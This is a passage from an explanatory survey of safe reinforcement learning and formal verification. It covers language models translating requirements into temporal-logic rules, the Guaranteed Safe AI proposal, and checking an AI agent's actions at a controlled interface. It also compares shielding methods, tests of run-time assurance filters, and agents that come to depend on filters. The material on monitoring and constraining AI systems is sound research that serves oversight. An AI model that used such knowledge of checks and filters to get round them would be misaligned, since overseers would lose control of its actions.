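where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of five translations are correct, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@3 is 0.9. The higher number helps a company only if somebody can recognise the correct formula among the three, and that person needs much of the skill the company was hoping to do without. Newcomb and Ochoa therefore also had the models explain in plain English which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the requirement.

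Accuracy is also difficult to define when a requirement is ambiguous. *LTLGuard* (2026) uses a grammar check and relevant examples to improve translations by small language models, but some ambiguous requirements still produced a different formula from the expected one. A strict evaluation counts these as errors even if the formula is a reasonable reading. When a rule is ambiguous, a company would do better to ask the person who wrote it what they meant.

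Developers have found partial remedies. ContrAgent translates each formula back into English so that a person can compare it with the original. For MENTOR, one language model writes the formulas and another invents example sessions and labels them as allowed or forbidden. A program then checks the formulas against the labels, and the models revise whichever is wrong. This would expose the missing "bulk" only if one of the examples involved a single appointment. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules correct. The agents' compliance also fell when weaker models did the translation.

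### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes to extend the pattern of model, rule and proof to AI in general. A guaranteed safe system would have a world model that describes how the AI affects its environment, a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or give a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the water tank, the world model is the possible changes in level, the specification is the four LTL formulas, and the verifier is the algorithm that computes the shield.

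The world model, like the tank's abstraction, only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification. This answers the simplest objection to using one, that nobody can model the whole world.

Deciding what to include in the model is harder. An engineer can list everything that affects the level in a tank, but it is much less clear what matters for an AI that gives medical advice to millions of people. A cautious model would have to include every reaction that nobody can rule out, and the verifier might then approve nothing, as when the drone's shield treated every gust as an opponent's move. Probabilistic limits would permit more, but they need reliable estimates of how likely each reaction is.

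Writing the specification is also difficult. Hong and colleagues found checkable rules for an agent's general behaviour in five sets of tests, all of which involved agents with a narrow job, such as airline customer service. They consider it far more difficult to write a complete set of rules for an agent with open-ended tasks and broad access to tools. They classify goals such as "prevent harm" as impossible to check.

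Verifying the model itself is also far off, because language models are vastly larger than the aircraft networks. A more practical design leaves the model unverified and checks each of its actions, as Agent-C does. The guarantee then covers only effects that pass through the checked interface. For a customer-service agent, that includes refunds and cancellations but not the advice it writes to customers.

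## Comparisons between methods and tests outside simulation

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on tasks they chose, which can mislead. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reran published comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning with the original code. Some comparisons gave only the safe agents easier starting positions, or tuned only the safe method's settings. Others made the ordinary agents learn how to carry on after a crash. When the researchers corrected for such differences, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

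### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hanna Krasowski, Jakob Thumm and colleagues, compares methods more evenly. Every method used the same set of safe states, so they differed only in how they handled an unsafe action. The methods were masking, which is another name for a pre-shield; replacement, which substitutes a random safe action or the action of a backup controller; and projection, which substitutes the closest safe action.

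The agents had to balance a pendulum or keep a simulated four-rotor drone hovering at one point despite random disturbances. The researchers used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration. No protected agent broke a safety rule.

The methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor task. The table gives the average reward after training for three of the algorithms, with brackets showing how often the method changed the agent's action. Rewards closer to zero are better. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and PPO appears in two versions, one with continuous actions and one with a fixed list of actions.

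| Algorithm | No protection | Random safe action | Backup controller | Closest safe action | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list | −0.11 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones did best on average across the five algorithms, but masking did better with TD3 and the backup controller with continuous PPO. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues recommend replacement partly because it is easy to program. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimization problem without a solution. Projection also chose actions that were only just safe, which left fewer safe actions at the next step.

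Protection did not always improve the reward. The unprotected PPO agent with a fixed list of actions did as well as the best protected one and had no violations in 30 test episodes, although all the unprotected algorithms caused violations in training. The unprotected agents using continuous PPO, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) ended with violation rates of about 95 per cent.

The results also depended on how the algorithm learned from corrections. Penalizing the agent for each unsafe proposal, as in the water tank, gave the best results on average. The designer can also record the substituted action as if the agent had chosen it. With random replacement and the fixed-list version of PPO, this lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the share of corrected actions from 2 to 82 per cent. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its own policy, but another program chose the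 substituted actions. Recording the substituted action did little harm with algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions.

Two small tasks can't establish a general ranking, and other comparisons that the survey cites gave different results. Ceusters and colleagues (2023) found that in energy management a backup controller did better than random safe actions. For self-driving cars, one study found that masking learned slightly faster than projection, while another found that projection reached the goal more often. In that second study, however, the masked agent had only three actions to choose from.

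The convergence result for the water tank covered only the best policy that the shield permits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that, with unlimited training, a sufficiently permissive filter still allows the best performance that any safe policy can achieve.

### Filters and cost limits in the same test

Researchers who study cost limits and those who study shields mostly use different tests. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares eight algorithms, at least six of which work with an expected cost, and uses the same cost threshold as Safety Gymnasium, 25. Shields are also harder to include in such a benchmark because, as *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, model-based filters usually need extra work before researchers can use them on a new task.

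Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, tested both approaches together. Their agent steers a drone boat that monitors water quality and has to find its way without a map. The filter uses a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive wherever the system is safe. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

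dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α(h) shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. Suppose h is the distance to a rock in metres and α(h) is 0.5h per second. The boat may then approach at up to 5 m/s from 10 metres away, but at only 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away.

Before the boat sets out, a program searches for situations in which the trained policy would act unsafely. A filter then keeps the boat out of those situations and away from any obstacles it detects. The search is probabilistic, so it doesn't give an absolute guarantee. The results come from a detailed simulator.

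| Training method | Goal reached, no filter | Goal reached, filter | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0% |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0% |
| PPO with a cost limit | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0% |

The penalty and the cost limit already prevented almost every collision, so the filter greatly improved safety only for plain PPO. All three agents reached the goal more often with the filter, but the results varied by several percentage points between runs. Marzari and colleagues also show a boat operating on real water, but leave rigorous real-world tests to future work.

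### Insulin advice for unfamiliar patients

A policy that stays within its safety limit in training may exceed it when the environment changes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested this with eight algorithms on a detailed simulator of people with diabetes. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and the simulated patient may not follow the advice. Patients also differ in how strongly they react to insulin, and the agent can't observe this directly.

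Policies that met the safety requirements for the training patients often violated them for new patients. Kwon and colleagues therefore added a shield after training. A neural network predicts each patient's blood glucose from their recent history, and the shield makes the agent less likely to choose doses and meals that would lead to dangerous levels. Fixed rules often miss such dangers because the effects of several doses can add up hours later.

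With the shield, patients treated by two cost-limited agents, CPO and PPO-Lag, spent 13 to 14 per cent more time within the target range. The tests covered three forms of diabetes and three age groups. The results are good evidence that a cost limit and a shield can complement each other, but this shield has no formal guarantee. Its predictions come from a learned model, which could be wrong about an unusual patient.

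The shield also makes most risky actions less likely without blocking them. It subtracts a penalty from the logarithm of an action's probability and then rescales the probabilities. If two doses are equally likely and the shield subtracts 3 for the larger one, its probability falls from 50 to about 5 per cent.

The shield blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrates when blood glucose is below 60 milligrams per decilitre. Between 60 and 80, it leaves the decision to the learned policy, because predictions in this range made it overreact to small errors. But glucose below 70 is already too low, so the predictive check is off when a patient crosses that limit.

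### Removing the filter after training

Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance for a filter that monitors an unverified controller and intervenes when necessary. One of its oldest forms is the simplex architecture, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in a 1996 report. It lets the main controller act until the system is about to leave a safe set, then switches to a simpler backup controller. Other filters make the smallest change to the main controller's command that keeps the system safe. The main controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot.

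Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out whether agents come to depend on such filters. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. Some filters switched to a backup controller, while others changed the agent's action as little as possible. The filters used either a safe set computed beforehand or a simulation of the backup controller during the run. The researchers also varied the learning algorithm and the penalties. They trained ten agents for each configuration and tested every agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

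In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. At a distance of d metres, the filter enforces a speed limit of about 0.2 + 0.002d m/s. This limit falls from 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres, which is still slightly too fast to dock, so the filter alone doesn't ensure success.

The table shows how often PPO agents succeeded after training with a simplex filter that simulates its backup controller.

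| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | no | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | no | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | yes | 89% | 92% |

Some agents became dependent on the filter, while others trained the same way did not. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries this risk, though penalizing interventions reduces it. Penalties had also reduced the problem in the Snake experiments without removing it.

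Success rates can hide how much an agent depends on its safety filter. The next table covers two-dimensional docking with a simplex filter that uses a precomputed safe set. The last two columns show how the agents behaved without the filter.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter | Steps per run | Steps that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 | 132 |
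| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 759 | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 703 | 1.2 |
| Filter, substituted action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

The agent in the third row docked almost as often without the filter as with it, but without it broke a speed limit in two thirds of its steps. Hamilton and colleagues measured dependence by the drop in reward and success, so this agent would pass their test, although an engineer who cares about the speed limit should still keep the filter on.

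The last row shows that PPO learns badly from substituted actions, as it did on the quadrotor. On the pendulum, agents trained this way lasted the full 200 steps with the filter but only 65 steps on average without it.

Across all the experiments, simply penalizing violations was among the most effective ways to train an agent that works without a filter. This supports Hamilton and colleagues' view that a good reward matters more than safe exploration. But an agent trained this way breaks the rules while it learns, so the approach is suited mainly to training in simulators. The docking results for SAC provide little evidence about dependence on the filter, because those agents almost never docked under any conditions.

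A policy can also be designed to depend on its safety filter. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents that decide how long to wait before sending the next control signal, to reduce communication. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds for a cart balancing a pole and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor. Both systems also strayed much further from their target states. With the filter in place, the policy could wait longer because the filter would step in if necessary.

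### Spacecraft controllers flown on drones

Tests on hardware are much rarer. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used quadrotors in a caged laboratory to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another in orbit. A program simulated the orbital motion, scaled it down to fit the room and had a quadrotor follow it. Cameras measured the quadrotor's actual position.

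The researchers trained 20 neural networks with PPO in simulation and chose four for the trials. The networks had to observe 99 points on the other spacecraft while using little fuel. The researchers trained them without a filter and did not train them further in the laboratory.

In the trials, a filter based on control barrier functions enforced six conditions at once. The spacecraft had to avoid a collision, stay within 1,000 metres, slow down as it approached and keep its speed below 1 m/s in each of three directions. The collision rule has the same form as the train's braking condition. If d is the distance between the centres of the two spacecraft, the closing speed v must satisfy

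v ≤ √(2 × 0.078 × (d − 10)),

where 0.078 m/s² is the maximum acceleration and 10 metres is the distance at which the spacecraft would touch. At 20 metres this allows about 1.2 m/s, but the rule about slowing down allows only 0.24 m/s. The stricter rule leaves a wide margin for errors in the model.

Dunlap and colleagues report that the networks and the filter handled real disturbances. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but the disturbances were those that affect a small aircraft indoors, and the orbital forces were still simulated. The laboratory also ran a second filter to keep the quadrotors from hitting each other or the walls. This second filter is closer to everyday use than the one under study, because it protects the equipment whatever controller a visiting team tests.

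A few other learned controllers have been tested on physical hardware. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kochdumper and colleagues tried action projection on an F1TENTH car, a small racing car for research. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Cofer and colleagues' flight test of a collision-avoidance neural network with run-time assurance. The model ships in the wave tank were also physical, but their monitors protected conventional steering. The learned ship controllers, like the aircraft networks that failed verification, were tested only on computers.

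Learning can also be used to decide when a safety filter intervenes. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, consider an autopilot that would be too expensive to verify. A verified recovery controller can take over, but this usually disrupts the flight, so they trained an agent to decide when to switch. In their experiments, it did better than a rule designed by engineers. The learned switch then needs checking, because a safe recovery controller is useless if it takes over too late.

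### Obstacles to routine use

There seems to be no well-documented case of a physical system in routine service that runs a learned controller with a formally computed shield. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues describe the uses of shielding in robotics and driving as first steps. The obstacles they name, which also arose in the earlier cases, are wrong models, models too large to analyse and errors in perception.

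Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues add several practical reasons. Checking actions has to be fast enough for the machine. One widely used method for computing safe sets becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables, and even the simplified quadrotor in their benchmark has six. Most research covers simple requirements, such as staying upright or reaching a place without hitting anything, but a car in traffic has to wait at a red light and drive on promptly when it turns green.

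Another obstacle is that an engineer has to know both verification methods and reinforcement learning. Results from one application are also hard to transfer to another because each has its own definition of safety. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues call for common benchmarks and for tools that automate more of these decisions.
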